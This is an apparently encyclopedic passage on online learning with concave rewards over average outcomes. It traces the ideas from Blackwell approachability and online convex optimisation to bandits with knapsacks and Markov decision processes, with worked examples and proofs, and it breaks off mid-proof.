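# Online learning with concave rewards over average outcomes, from bandits with knapsacks to Markov decision processes

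## A reward computed from the average of many outcomes

Online learning with concave rewards is an area of sequential decision theory in which a learner acts repeatedly and each action produces a vector of measured outcomes. The learner's score is a concave function of the average of those vectors over the whole run. In most of reinforcement learning, by contrast, each action produces one number and the score is the sum. Agrawal and Devanur (2014) posed the problem for repeated choices among a fixed set of actions in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*. Cheung (2019) extended it to settings where an action also changes the state in which the learner acts next, in *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*. Both papers draw on an older theory of steering an average toward a target, which goes back to a theorem David Blackwell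 published in 1956.

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two actions, or arms. Arm 1 always produces the outcome vector (1, 0) and arm 2 always produces (0, 1). The score is the smaller coordinate of the average outcome. A learner who plays only one arm scores 0, because the other arm's coordinate stays at 0. A learner who alternates ends with the average (1/2, 1/2) and scores 1/2, which is the best possible.

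No ordinary reward makes alternation the unique best plan. Suppose each play of arm 1 earns r₁ and each play of arm 2 earns r₂, so n₁ plays of arm 1 and n₂ plays of arm 2 earn n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ in total. If r₁ and r₂ differ, the best plan is to play the arm with the larger reward forever. If they are equal, every sequence earns the same, including the two that should score 0.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this for discounted sums, where later rewards count for less. A single reward per state and action can reproduce a multi-objective ranking of policies only if the ranking comes from a fixed linear weighting of the objectives. Such a reward cannot express "maximise the worst objective" unless one objective is the lowest under every policy. The theorem concerns the whole ranking. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the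 current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. Alternating between two arms is not such a policy, because with a single state the policy would have to choose the same arm every time.

Constraints cause a similar problem. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines the claim that maximising a sum of scalar rewards can capture any goal. One of its counterexamples is the goal of maximising one expected sum while keeping another non-negative. This goal can violate the independence and continuity axioms that a scalar representation needs.

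### The average of g against g of the average

Let g be the concave reward, V_t the outcome vector at step t, and V̄_T the average of the first T outcome vectors. The learner tries to make g(V̄_T) large. Scoring each vector on arrival and averaging the scores would be simpler, but in the two-arm example that average is 0 whatever the learner does, because every vector contains a 0 and so every g(V_t) is 0. In the same example, g(V̄_T) is 1/2 if the learner alternates between the arms.

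Jensen's inequality fixes the direction of the gap. For any concave g,

(1/T) · Σ g(V_t) ≤ g(V̄_T),

with equality when g is linear. Maximising the step-by-step scores therefore means maximising a lower bound on the real objective, and here the bound is worthless.

The same inequality, E[g(V̄_T)] ≤ g(E[V̄_T]), holds when the average is random. Suppose the learner picks an arm by tossing a fair coin at each step. The expected average is (1/2, 1/2), where g equals 1/2. But after two tosses, the learner has picked both arms with probability only 1/2, so the expected value of g is 1/4. After 100 tosses it is about 0.46, and the gap below 1/2 shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

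This gap does not always shrink. If the learner tosses the coin once and then plays the chosen arm forever, the expected average is still (1/2, 1/2), but every run earns a reward of 0.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three objectives used in multi-objective reinforcement learning: the utility of the expected return, the expected utility of a run's return, and the sum of per-step utilities. All three have the same optimal policy when the utility is linear, but each can have a different one when it is non-linear. The paper's example is a firm that rotates three workers through toxic tasks. A single day's dose, a month's total or the average over years can each injure a worker, and the paper argues that a responsible schedule has to weigh all of these at once.

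*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example that shows how much the criteria can differ. One policy has 1.5 times the expected return of another in both objectives, but its scalarised return is zero in every episode. Cheung's objective is g(V̄_T) for the actual run, so a learner who tosses the coin once is scored on the outcomes of that run, not on their expectation.

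Jensen's inequality also gives the benchmark for the bandit version. If a scheme spends an expected fraction pᵢ of its steps on arm i, its expected average outcome is Σ pᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the mean outcome vector of arm i, so its expected score is at most g(Σ pᵢvᵢ). This holds even if the scheme reacts to the past. Agrawal and Devanur conclude that no scheme beats the best fixed mixture of arms in expectation. In the two-arm example, the best mixture plays each arm half the time and scores 1/2.

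### What a concave reward can express

Fairness is the most obvious use of concave rewards. The smaller-coordinate score protects the worst outcome, and Cheung also considers the sum of the κ smallest coordinates, which protects the κ worst. *Online Allocation with Concave, Diminishing-Returns Objectives* (2025) measures welfare across n people with utilities uᵢ using a smoother family, the p-mean ((1/n) Σ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p). This is the plain average at p = 1 and approaches the minimum as p falls toward minus infinity.

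Targets work through a shortfall. If outcome k should average at least ζ_k, Cheung uses

g(w) = 1 − (1/K) · Σ max(0, ζ_k − w_k)²,

where K is the number of outcomes. Missing a target by a little costs little, and exceeding it earns nothing. An advertiser who wants equal numbers of clicks from different cities has a target of the same kind. Since too many clicks from one city count against the mixture, g need not increase in every coordinate.

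In Agrawal and Devanur's coverage example, m sensors watch N points, with N far larger than m. Readings sometimes fail, and every point needs b successful readings within T attempts. The outcome vector has one coordinate per sensor, which records a successful reading. The average vectors that give every point enough successful readings form a convex set, and minus the distance to that set is a concave reward. The error bounds grow with the number of coordinates, which stays at m even though there are N requirements.

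A concave reward can impose a soft limit on spending by penalizing any excess. If w₁ is average revenue, w₂ is average spending and b is the allowance per step, then w₁ − c · max(0, w₂ − b) is concave for any c ≥ 0. Problems where the process ends once the money runs out are harder and have had their own literature since 2013.

Some reasonable goals are not concave. If the goal is to meet as many targets as possible, the reward jumps when an average crosses a threshold, so getting halfway to a target earns nothing, whereas a concave reward would give at least half the credit. The dose-response curves of Mertens and colleagues are S-shaped, so they are convex in one part and concave in another. The guarantees for concave rewards do not cover either case.

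### Concave, Lipschitz, smooth

Nearly every theorem in this area assumes one or more of the following about g.

- **Concave** means g(λu + (1−λ)w) ≥ λg(u) + (1−λ)g(w) for every λ between 0 and 1. A mixture of two averages is worth at least the mixture of their scores, and any tangent plane to g lies on or above it.
- **L-Lipschitz** means |g(u) − g(w)| ≤ L‖u − w‖. An error in the average costs at most L times its size. The smaller-coordinate score has L = 1 if one measures distance by the largest coordinate difference.
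- **β-smooth** means that g has a gradient everywhere and the gradient changes by at most β‖u − w‖ between u and w. The tangent plane at w then overestimates g(u) by at most (β/2)‖u − w‖², so it is a good guide nearby.

The smaller-coordinate score is Lipschitz but not smooth. Its gradient is (1, 0) where the first coordinate is smaller and (0, 1) where the second is smaller, so it jumps across the diagonal. On the diagonal there are many tangent planes, and "gradient" here means the slope of any of them (strictly, a supergradient). The squared-shortfall reward is smooth, with β = 2/K in Euclidean distance. Smoothness often allows faster learning.

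The averages move slowly, because V̄_t − V̄_{t−1} = (V_t − V̄_{t−1})/t. One action at step 1,000 shifts each coordinate by at most a thousandth, so an imbalance built up over many steps takes a comparable number of steps to undo.

### Regret, bandits and optimism

Regret measures what the learner lost by not knowing the best plan from the start. Here it is a per-step quantity, the best achievable value of g minus g(V̄_T). An anytime regret bound holds at every time T without the learner knowing T in advance. In Cheung's definition, for any failure probability δ there are constants c and C such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most c/T^α, with some α > 0, for all T ≥ C.

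In the two-arm example, alternating between the arms gives zero regret at even T and 1/(2T) at odd T, so it satisfies an anytime bound. A learner that knows the run will last 1,000 steps could instead play arm 1 for the first 500 and arm 2 for the rest. Its regret would be zero at step 1,000, but at step 500 it would be 1/2, the maximum.

In that example the learner knows what each arm does, but in the bandit problem it doesn't. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the standard version, which has m arms, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. Each round the learner picks an arm and sees only that arm's reward. For example, a news site that chooses one headline to show a visitor learns only whether the visitor clicked on that headline. The learner has to explore arms whose value is uncertain and also exploit what it has already learned.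 Total regret over T rounds is T times the best arm's mean reward, minus the sum of the mean rewards of the arms played. The concave version differs only in that the learner sees an outcome vector instead of a reward and its score is g of the average outcome vector instead of the sum of rewards.

A learner can estimate an arm's mean outcome more accurately the more often it plays that arm. After N plays, the observed mean lies within √(2 log T / N) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. This bound on the error is called the confidence radius, and it halves when the number of plays quadruples.

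A crude algorithm tries each of two arms N times and then commits to the one that looks better. Exploring adds about N to the regret, and committing to the wrong arm adds at most about √(log T / N) in each later round. Setting N near T^(2/3) balances these two sources of regret and gives total regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

An optimistic learner does better by adding the confidence radius to each arm's observed mean and playing the arm with the highest resulting upper confidence bound. With high probability, every bound is at least the arm's true mean, so the highest bound is at least the best arm's mean. The loss in any round is then at most the gap between the played arm's bound and its mean, which is no more than twice its radius. Playing an arm shrinks its radius, and summing the radii over all rounds gives a total regret of order √(mT) up to logarithms,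 or √(m/T) per step.

When outcomes are vectors, the learner needs both an upper and a lower bound for each estimate, because a coordinate may be a cost, for which the optimistic guess is the lower bound.

### The weights that make the average look worst

Concavity allows the learner to trade g for something linear. The device is the Fenchel dual,

g*(θ) = max over w of g(w) + θ·w,

where w ranges over all possible averages, that is, vectors with K coordinates between 0 and 1. The dual vector θ plays the role of minus a gradient, so −θ lists a weight for each outcome. The identity on which much of the later work rests is

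g(w) = min over θ of g*(θ) − θ·w.

For a fixed θ, the right-hand side is a linear function of w with slope −θ, and g*(θ) is the lowest intercept that keeps it on or above g everywhere. The concave function g therefore equals the lowest of its tangent planes at every w.

Since g* is defined as a maximum, g*(θ) ≥ g(w) + θ·w, so the right-hand side is at least g(w) for every θ. To show equality, let s be a gradient of g at w and let θ = −s. Concavity gives g(y) ≤ g(w) + s·(y − w) for every y, which rearranges to g(y) − s·y ≤ g(w) − s·w. So the maximum that defines g*(−s) occurs at w, and the right-hand side equals g(w). If g is L-Lipschitz, we only need to search vectors θ of size at most L, in the norm dual to the one used to measure distances between averages (the Euclidean norm is its own dual).

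For the smaller-coordinate score the identity has a plain meaning. Let the weights −θ be non-negative and sum to 1. A weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller number, and it equals the smaller number when the two are the same, so g*(θ) = 0. What remains is

min(w₁, w₂) = the minimum of λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ over weights λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 that sum to 1.

The formula uses the weights on the outcomes that give the average its lowest value. The minimum also includes vectors θ that are not weights, but by the first half of the proof they never give a lower value. After seven plays of arm 1 and three of arm 2, the average is (0.7, 0.3). Equal weights give it a value of 0.5. Putting all the weight on the second outcome gives 0.3, which is the true score.

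The learner can also use those weights to choose its next arm. When all the weight is on the second outcome, arm 1 is worth 0 and arm 2 is worth 1, so the learner plays arm 2. Once the second coordinate overtakes the first, the weights swap and the learner plays arm 1. An ordinary scalar reward can therefore produce alternation, provided the reward changes with the history.

### Online convex optimisation

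The learner has to choose the weights θ while outcomes are still arriving. For any given w, g*(θ) − θ·w is convex in θ, so a well-developed theory applies to this choice.

In online convex optimisation, as Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, describes it, the learner picks a point x_t from a convex set in each round. Only then does it see a convex loss function ℓ_t, and it pays ℓ_t(x_t). The losses need not come from any fixed distribution. An opponent who knows the learner's past choices may pick them, as long as they stay bounded. Regret compares the learner with the best single point in hindsight:

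Σ ℓ_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ ℓ_t(x).

If this total grows more slowly than T, then in the long run the learner does as well per round as if it had known the best fixed point from the start. In a foreword written in 2026 for Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi calls the per-round version the online counterpart of estimation error in statistics. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) credits Gordon with introducing the setting in 1999 and Zinkevich with naming the subject in 2003.

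The basic method is a gradient step. After seeing ℓ_t, the learner moves a short distance in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and if that takes it outside the convex set it returns to the nearest point inside:

x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t − η_t ∇ℓ_t(x_t)).

The step size η_t sets how strongly one round's loss affects the next choice. With steps that shrink like 1/√t, total regret is of order √T times the size of the set times the steepness of the losses. No method improves on √T for convex losses in general. *A Linearly Convergent Conditional Gradient Algorithm* (2013) gives log T as the best rate when every loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola.

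In this setting the learner sees the whole loss function and can compute the loss at any other point, whereas a bandit learner sees only a number or vector for the arm it played. A learner with a concave reward faces both kinds of problem. It has to estimate the arms from partial observations, but once it observes an outcome vector, it can compute the loss of every possible θ.

### When actions move the state

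A Markov decision process generalises the bandit from one state to many. At each step the learner observes the current state s, takes an action a, receives an outcome vector with mean v(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In Cheung's version the learner knows the states, the actions and g, but has to learn v and p. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use everything observed so far. A stationary policy uses only the current state, though it may randomise.

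When rewards are scalar, planning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the expected value of what follows. A non-linear score breaks this split, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out for utilities of a run's total return. How much an outcome adds to the score depends on what else the learner has collected. With the two-arm vectors, the smaller coordinate of (1, 0) + (0, 1) is 1, but the smaller coordinates of the two vectors add up to 0.

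With one state, a stationary policy can be optimal in the long run. For example, tossing a fair coin at every step brings the two-arm score to 1/2 in the limit. But if the arms are in different states, several steps apart, a fresh toss at every step would send the learner back and forth between them. If the steps between the arms produce the outcome (0, 0), the learner would then spend much of its time getting that outcome.

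## Steering an average toward a target, 1956 to 2011

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked when a player can force the average of a sequence of vectors into a chosen set. In each round, the player picks a mixed action p (a probability distribution over actions) and an opponent picks a mixed action q. The outcome vector V_t then has mean v(p, q), which is linear in p and in q. The player knows v but not how the opponent will act. The target is a closed convex set S, and the player wants the distance from the average outcome V̄_T to S to go to zero against every opponent. The negative of this distance is a concave reward, so this is the problem of the previous section with an adversary in place of fixed distributions.

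For scalar payoffs in a single round, von Neumann's minimax theorem says that if the player can secure an expected payoff of c when told the opponent's mixed strategy q, then some fixed mixed strategy p secures c against every q. The analogous claim can fail for vector payoffs. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example in which the player picks x and the opponent picks y, both between 0 and 1, the outcome is (x, y), and the target is the diagonal. A player who knew y could reach the target by choosing x = y, but no fixed x reaches it for every y.

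Over many rounds the player can still reach the diagonal by playing x = 0 whenever its running average is above the opponent's and x = 1 whenever it is below. The gap between the two averages then shrinks to zero.

### Blackwell's condition, rule and rate

By Blackwell's theorem, the player can steer the average to S exactly when, for every q, there is a reply p with v(p, q) in S. The algorithm uses the equivalent condition that for every half-space containing S, some single p keeps v(p, q) in that half-space for all q.

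The minimax theorem connects the two conditions. A half-space is the set of w with u·w ≤ c, so keeping the mean outcome inside it is a scalar game with payoff u·v(p, q). If the player can answer each q with some p that puts v(p, q) in S, then for any half-space containing S, the minimax theorem gives one p that keeps the mean outcome inside it against every q. Conversely, suppose some q has no such answer. The mean outcomes available against that q form a convex set that misses S, so a plane separates the two sets, and no p can keep the mean outcome on S's side against that q.

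The player finds the point y_t of S nearest to the current average V̄_t and sets u = V̄_t − y_t. The half-space of points w with u·(w − y_t) ≤ 0 contains S, and the player chooses p so that the next mean outcome lies in this half-space. If the average is already in S, the player may take any action.

In the two-arm example, let S be the set where both coordinates are at least 1/2. After seven plays of arm 1 and three of arm 2, the average is (0.7, 0.3), and the nearest point of S is (0.7, 0.5). These points differ only in the second coordinate, so the rule plays arm 2 until each arm has seven plays.

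The rate comes from following the squared distance. Write d_t for the distance from V̄_t to S. The new average is (t·V̄_t + V_{t+1})/(t+1), and its distance to S is at most its distance to y_t, so

(t+1)² d²_{t+1} ≤ t² d²_t + 2t (V̄_t − y_t)·(V_{t+1} − y_t) + ‖V_{t+1} − y_t‖².

The rule makes the middle term at most zero in expectation. If outcomes and points of S are never more than B apart, the last term is at most B². The expected value of t²d²_t therefore grows by at most B² per round and is at most TB² after T rounds, which gives

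expected distance at time T ≤ B/√T.

If S lies in the K-dimensional unit cube, then B is at most √K and the bound is √(K/T). The opponent can make each new outcome miss the target by a constant amount, but cannot make these misses point, on average, in the direction of the existing error. The accumulated error therefore grows like √T, as in a random walk, and dividing it by T gives an average error that shrinks like 1/√T.

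### The Frank-Wolfe step

In *An algorithm for quadratic programming*, Frank and Wolfe (1956) published a method for optimising a known function, with no opponent, over a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces and finitely many corners. According to a survey by Bomze, Rinaldi and Zeffiro (2021), the original method handled quadratic objectives, and later authors extended it to other smooth functions.

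To maximise a concave g, the method replaces g at the current point w_t by its tangent plane and finds the corner z_t where that plane is highest. It then moves part of the way there:

w_{t+1} = (1 − η_t) w_t + η_t z_t.

The new point is a mixture of points in the polytope, so it never needs projecting back.

A running average takes such a step, because V̄_{t+1} = (1 − 1/(t+1)) V̄_t + (1/(t+1)) V_{t+1}. In the bandit problem, the polytope consists of all mixtures of the arms' mean vectors vᵢ, and each corner is the mean vector of an arm. Suppose a learner knows these vectors and the outcomes have no noise. If it always plays the arm with the largest ∇g(V̄_t)·vᵢ, its average outcome follows the Frank-Wolfe method with step size 1/(t+1).

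How fast this works depends on smoothness. Let h_t be the best value of g on the polytope minus g(V̄_t). The tangent plane lies on or above g, so at its highest corner it is at least as high as the best value of g. A step of size η therefore closes at least a fraction η of the gap, minus an error for the curvature of g. If g is β-smooth and the polytope has width R,

h_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η) h_t + βη²R²/2.

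Setting η = 1/(t+1) and multiplying by t+1 shows that t·h_t grows by at most βR²/(2(t+1)) per step. Summing over steps gives h_T ≤ βR²(1 + ln T)/(2T), which shrinks much faster than 1/√T.

When there is no opponent, Blackwell's rule is a special case of this method. If g is minus half the squared distance to S, its gradient at V̄_t is y_t − V̄_t, so the Frank-Wolfe step picks the action that moves the average furthest in that direction. Agrawal and Devanur pointed this out in 2014.

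If the objective is not smooth, the method can converge to a suboptimal average. Suppose we add a third arm that always produces (0.6, 0.6), and the score is the smaller coordinate of the average. Playing only arm 3 scores 0.6. But the method picks arm 1 when the first coordinate is smaller, because the gradient is then (1, 0), and arm 2 when the second is smaller. If it breaks ties in favour of the first coordinate, it alternates between arms 1 and 2 and scores only 1/2.

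### Online gradient descent

The trouble in that example is that the weights jump. Online gradient descent moves them in small steps instead. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) introduced it for decisions whose loss is known only afterwards, such as choosing what a factory should produce before knowing what the goods will be worth. The update is the projected gradient step from the previous section, with a constant step size η. The gradient of the round's loss at x_t is denoted ∇_t.

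The proof that regret grows only like √T again follows a squared distance, this time to an arbitrary fixed point x of the convex set. Projection onto the set never increases the distance to x, so

‖x_{t+1} − x‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x‖² − 2η ∇_t·(x_t − x) + η²‖∇_t‖².

By convexity, the learner's loss exceeds that of x by at most ∇_t·(x_t − x). Whenever the learner does worse than x by a wide margin, the step therefore brings it closer to x, and that can't go on for long in a bounded set. If the set has width R and gradients have length at most G, summing over T rounds gives

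total regret ≤ R²/(2η) + ηTG²/2.

The choice η = R/(G√T) makes this RG√T.

In the three-arm example, the learner can update the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by online gradient descent, with loss λ·V_t, and play the arm with the highest weighted value. If the weights start equal, it plays arm 3, whose weighted value is 0.6, compared with 1/2 for each of the other arms. Arm 3's coordinates are equal, so the weights don't change and the learner keeps scoring 0.6.

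### Turning low regret into approachability

Blackwell noticed that his theorem yields low-regret algorithms, with essentially the guarantee that James Hannan proved for repeated games at about the same time. For decades, many researchers regarded approachability as a strictly stronger tool than regret minimization. In a 2011 conference paper, Abernethy and colleagues proved that an algorithm for either problem can serve as a subroutine for the other.

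The direction from low regret to approachability starts from a formula for distance. For a convex set S, let h_S(θ) be the largest value of θ·y over y in S. Then

dist(w, S) = max over ‖θ‖ ≤ 1 of θ·w − h_S(θ).

This is the Fenchel identity of the previous section with g equal to minus the distance. The best θ is the unit vector that points from S toward w.

Each round then goes as follows.

1. An online learner, for instance one using gradient descent, proposes a vector θ_t of length at most 1.
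2. The half-space of points w with θ_t·w ≤ h_S(θ_t) contains S. By Blackwell's condition the player can choose a p_t that keeps the mean outcome there against every q.
3. The opponent acts. Write v_t for the mean outcome v(p_t, q_t).
4. The online learner receives the convex loss ℓ_t(θ) = h_S(θ) − θ·v_t and updates θ.

Step 2 guarantees that ℓ_t(θ_t) is never negative. The distance formula says that the distance from the average of the v_t to S equals minus the smallest value, over θ, of the average loss. Therefore

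distance = (1/T) · [−min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ)] ≤ (1/T) · [Σ ℓ_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ ℓ_t(θ)] = regret/T.

The unit ball has diameter 2, and when S lies in the unit cube the gradients have length at most √K, so online gradient descent gives a distance of at most 2√(K/T). This matches Blackwell's rate up to a factor of 2. To use linear losses, Abernethy and colleagues first extend S to a cone, which loosens the bound by a constant factor that depends on the size of S.

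For the reverse direction, they build a game whose outcome vector records the learner's loss and the round's loss function. The target set contains the vectors for which the learner has no regret. Blackwell's condition holds because a player who knew the loss function in advance could choose the point that minimizes it.

The reduction gave a faster algorithm for calibrated forecasting, which requires that it rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast was a 30% chance of rain. For a tolerance of ε, earlier algorithms needed time polynomial in 1/ε, and the new one needed time proportional to log(1/ε) per forecast.

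Despite the equivalence, the distance to S and the online learner's regret can differ. If S contains every possible outcome, the distance is zero from the start, but the learner may still have regret. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (2024) studies when a reduction preserves exact rates.

### What an adversary can prevent

Blackwell's theorem requires a target that the player could reach if it knew q. A more ambitious target is the best score that any fixed mixture would have earned against the outcomes that occurred. This target depends on the opponent's choices, and in 2009 two groups worked out the conditions under which a learner can reach it.

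Even-Dar, Kleinberg and colleagues, in *Online Learning for Global Cost Functions*, considered a scheduler that divides each job among n machines. In each round the scheduler chooses the shares and then sees the load that the whole job would place on each machine. The cost C is a function of the machines' average loads, such as the largest of them, and C* is the cost of the best fixed division in hindsight. If each whole job would place a load of 1 on one machine and 1/2 on another, the division that minimizes the largest average load gives them 1/3 and 2/3 of each job, so each carries a load of 1/3.

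They proved that average regret vanishes at the rate √(n/T) if C is convex, C* is concave as a function of the average full loads, and both are Lipschitz. The proof applies Blackwell's theorem to pairs (x, y), where x is the vector of loads received and y is the vector of full loads. The pairs with C(x) ≤ C*(y) form a convex set, and a scheduler who knew the mean of y could reach that set by using the best division.

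Minimising a convex cost is the same as maximising a concave reward, and the guarantee fails without that curvature. Suppose the cost is √x₁ + √x₂, which favours putting all the work on one machine. The adversary starts with many rounds of the same tiny load δ on both machines. If the scheduler has divided the work fairly evenly, the adversary stops. If more than two thirds has gone to machine 1, the adversary raises that machine's load to 1 for the same number of rounds. The scheduler then has to move to machine 2, so its load ends up divided anyway. In hindsight, using machine 2 throughout would have cost only √δ. Even-Dar and colleagues show that an adversary can force any algorithm's cost to be at least √(1/3) + √(2/3), or about 1.39, times the best cost.

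Constraints cause failure even when everything is linear. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) studied a player who maximises average reward while keeping an average penalty at or below a limit. In its counterexample, each side has two actions and the penalty limit is 0.

| | Opponent plays column 1 | Opponent plays column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays row 1 | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
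| Player plays row 2 | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

Let q be the fraction of rounds in which the opponent played column 2. If q is at most 1/2, always playing row 1 would have met the limit and earned 1 per round, so the best value in hindsight is 1.

The opponent first plays column 2 until the player has used row 1 in at most three quarters of all rounds so far. This must eventually happen if the player respects the limit, because against column 2 alone the player can use row 1 only half the time. The opponent then plays column 1 for as many rounds as it has just played column 2, and starts again.

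At the end of each such cycle, q is 1/2, so the best value in hindsight is 1. Let t be the number of rounds by then, and let t′ be the number of rounds when the opponent last switched to column 1, so t′ ≥ t/2. The player used row 1 at most 3t′/4 times before the switch and at most t − t′ times after it, for a total of at most t − t′/4 ≤ 7t/8. Row 2 never earns a positive reward, so the average reward is at most 7/8 infinitely often. The player had to use row 1 less to limit penalties while the opponent played column 2, and it could not recover the lost reward after column 1 made that restraint unnecessary.

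If the player can meet the constraint against every q, they can always attain a lower target, the convex hull of the best value in hindsight. This is the highest convex function of q that never exceeds that value. In the counterexample it is 1 − q, which guarantees only 1/2 when q is 1/2. Mannor and colleagues also prove that the player cannot attain any higher continuous target when there is a single constraint. If the penalties depend only on the player's actions, the best value in hindsight is already convex in q and the player can attain it.

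Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious regret minimization*, later avoided the impossibility by weakening the benchmark, requiring it to keep to its budget over every window of K rounds. Drawing the columns from a fixed distribution also removes the difficulty, because the opponent's tactic depends on changing columns. If each column came up half the time at random, row 1 would earn 1 per round with an average penalty near 0.

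All these learners know, or can compute after each round, what every action would have produced. Even-Dar's scheduler sees the load on machines it didn't use, and Blackwell's player knows v. Agrawal and Devanur observe that Blackwell's problem requires no statistical estimation, because the only unknown is the opponent's behaviour. In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004), the learner sees only the loss of the point it chose, but the losses are single numbers that add up over time.

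With bandit feedback and vector outcomes, the learner has an easier opponent because each arm's distribution stays fixed. But the learner doesn't know the vectors vᵢ, so it can't compute which arm would offset the current error.

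## Bandits with limited resources, from 2013

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013; journal version 2018) solved a version of the bandit problem with vector outcomes in which one component is a reward and the others are the amounts of limited resources used. The name comes from the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited size.

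There are m arms and d resources. Each pull of an arm earns a reward and uses some amount of each resource, all between 0 and 1. These d + 1 numbers form the outcome vector. Each arm has its own fixed distribution over outcome vectors, and the learner doesn't know these distributions. Resource i has a budget Bᵢ. Play stops when the total use of some resource exceeds its budget, and the pull that exceeds it earns nothing. Time is one of the d resources, with a budget of T rounds. The learner may also skip a round, which earns nothing and uses only time.

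A shop with B items to sell to T customers fits this model. Each arm is a price, a sale earns that price and uses one item, and a refusal uses only time. The shop loses more by exploring than an ordinary bandit learner does, because an item sold at a trial price of 10 cents is no longer there for a customer who would have paid a dollar.

### A mixture that beats both arms

Suppose the learner has 100 rounds and 50 units of a resource. Each pull of arm 1 earns 1 and uses one unit, while each pull of arm 2 earns 0.4 and uses none. Pulling only arm 1 earns 50 before the resource runs out, and pulling only arm 2 earns 40 over the 100 rounds. Pulling each arm 50 times earns 50 + 20 = 70.

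The advantage can be much larger. In an example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues, each play of an arm earns 1 and uses one unit of that arm's own resource, with B units of each resource available. With n arms and enough time, a learner who plays only one arm earns B, while a learner who rotates through all of them earns nB. With two arms, the resource uses are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the alternation example. The learner therefore has to look for the best mixture of arms rather than the best single arm, as it would in an ordinary bandit problem.

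### The linear program and its prices

Let r(x) be the mean reward of arm x and cᵢ(x) its mean use of resource i. If every pull produced exactly its mean outcome and the learner could make fractional pulls, the best plan would solve a linear program. With ξₓ for the number of pulls of arm x,

maximise Σ ξₓ r(x) subject to Σ ξₓ cᵢ(x) ≤ Bᵢ for every resource i, and ξₓ ≥ 0.

Call its value OPT_LP. In the example it is 70, with 50 pulls of each arm.

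The real benchmark, OPT, is the expected total reward of the best dynamic policy, which knows all the distributions and can adapt to the remaining supplies. Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any polynomial-time algorithm can compute this policy. The linear program is easy to solve, and its value is an upper bound on OPT.

The proof assigns a price ηᵢ to each unit of resource i. The prices must be high enough that no arm's reward exceeds the total price of the resources it uses, so Σ ηᵢcᵢ(x) ≥ r(x) for every arm x. Among such prices, the proof uses those that minimize the total value of the initial supplies, Σ Bᵢηᵢ. By linear programming duality, this minimum equals OPT_LP. In the example, the price is 0.4 for a round and 0.6 for a unit of the other resource. Each arm's reward then equals the total price of the resources it uses, and the initial supplies are worth 100 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6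 = 70.

Under any policy, the sum of the rewards so far and the value of the remaining supplies starts at OPT_LP. A pull of arm x adds r(x) on average and removes supplies worth at least r(x) on average, so the expected sum never rises. If the policy never overdraws a budget, its final reward is at most the final sum, so its expected reward is at most OPT_LP. The last pull may overdraw each resource by up to one unit. When all budgets equal B, this loosens the bound by at most OPT_LP/B, which is small relative to OPT_LP if B is large.

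Under the same accounting, a learner loses reward by pulling arms that earn less than the value of the resources they use at these prices, or by leaving valuable resources unused. Some optimal plan uses at most d arms, each of which earns exactly the value of the resources it uses. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) still uses this model and a similar linear relaxation.

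### Learning the prices

A learner that knew the right prices could simply pull the arm with the highest reward per unit of cost, breaking ties so as to use up its supplies evenly. The primal-dual algorithm of Badanidiyuru and colleagues learns the prices while it learns the arms. It first rescales the units so that every budget equals the smallest one, B. A round then uses B/T units of time. The algorithm pulls each arm once, sets every price vᵢ to 1, and repeats these steps until a budget runs out:

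1. For each arm, compute an upper confidence bound on its mean reward and a lower confidence bound on its mean use of each resource.
2. Add up the arm's estimated resource uses, each multiplied by its current price.
3. Pull the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to estimated cost.
4. Multiply each price vᵢ by (1 + ε) raised to the pulled arm's estimated use of resource i, with ε = √(ln d / B).

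In the two-arm example, B is 50, ε is about 0.118, and each round uses half a unit of time. Suppose the outcomes have no noise, so one pull of each arm reveals its outcome exactly. Arm 1 has the better ratio when the resource's price is less than 0.75 times the price of time. Both prices start at 1, so the algorithm pulls arm 2, which raises only the price of time. After six such pulls, the resource's price falls below 0.75 times the price of time, and the algorithm alternates between the arms from then on. It makes 47 pulls of arm 1 and 53 of arm 2, for a total reward of 68.2 out of a possible 70.

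The proof for the noiseless case has two parts. Let y_t be the prices at round t, scaled to sum to 1. The optimal plan earns OPT_LP and uses at most B of each resource, so at these prices it costs at most B. It therefore earns at least OPT_LP/B per unit of cost. Some arm in the plan does at least as well, and the algorithm pulls the arm with the best ratio, so

reward in round t ≥ (OPT_LP / B) × (cost of round t at prices y_t).

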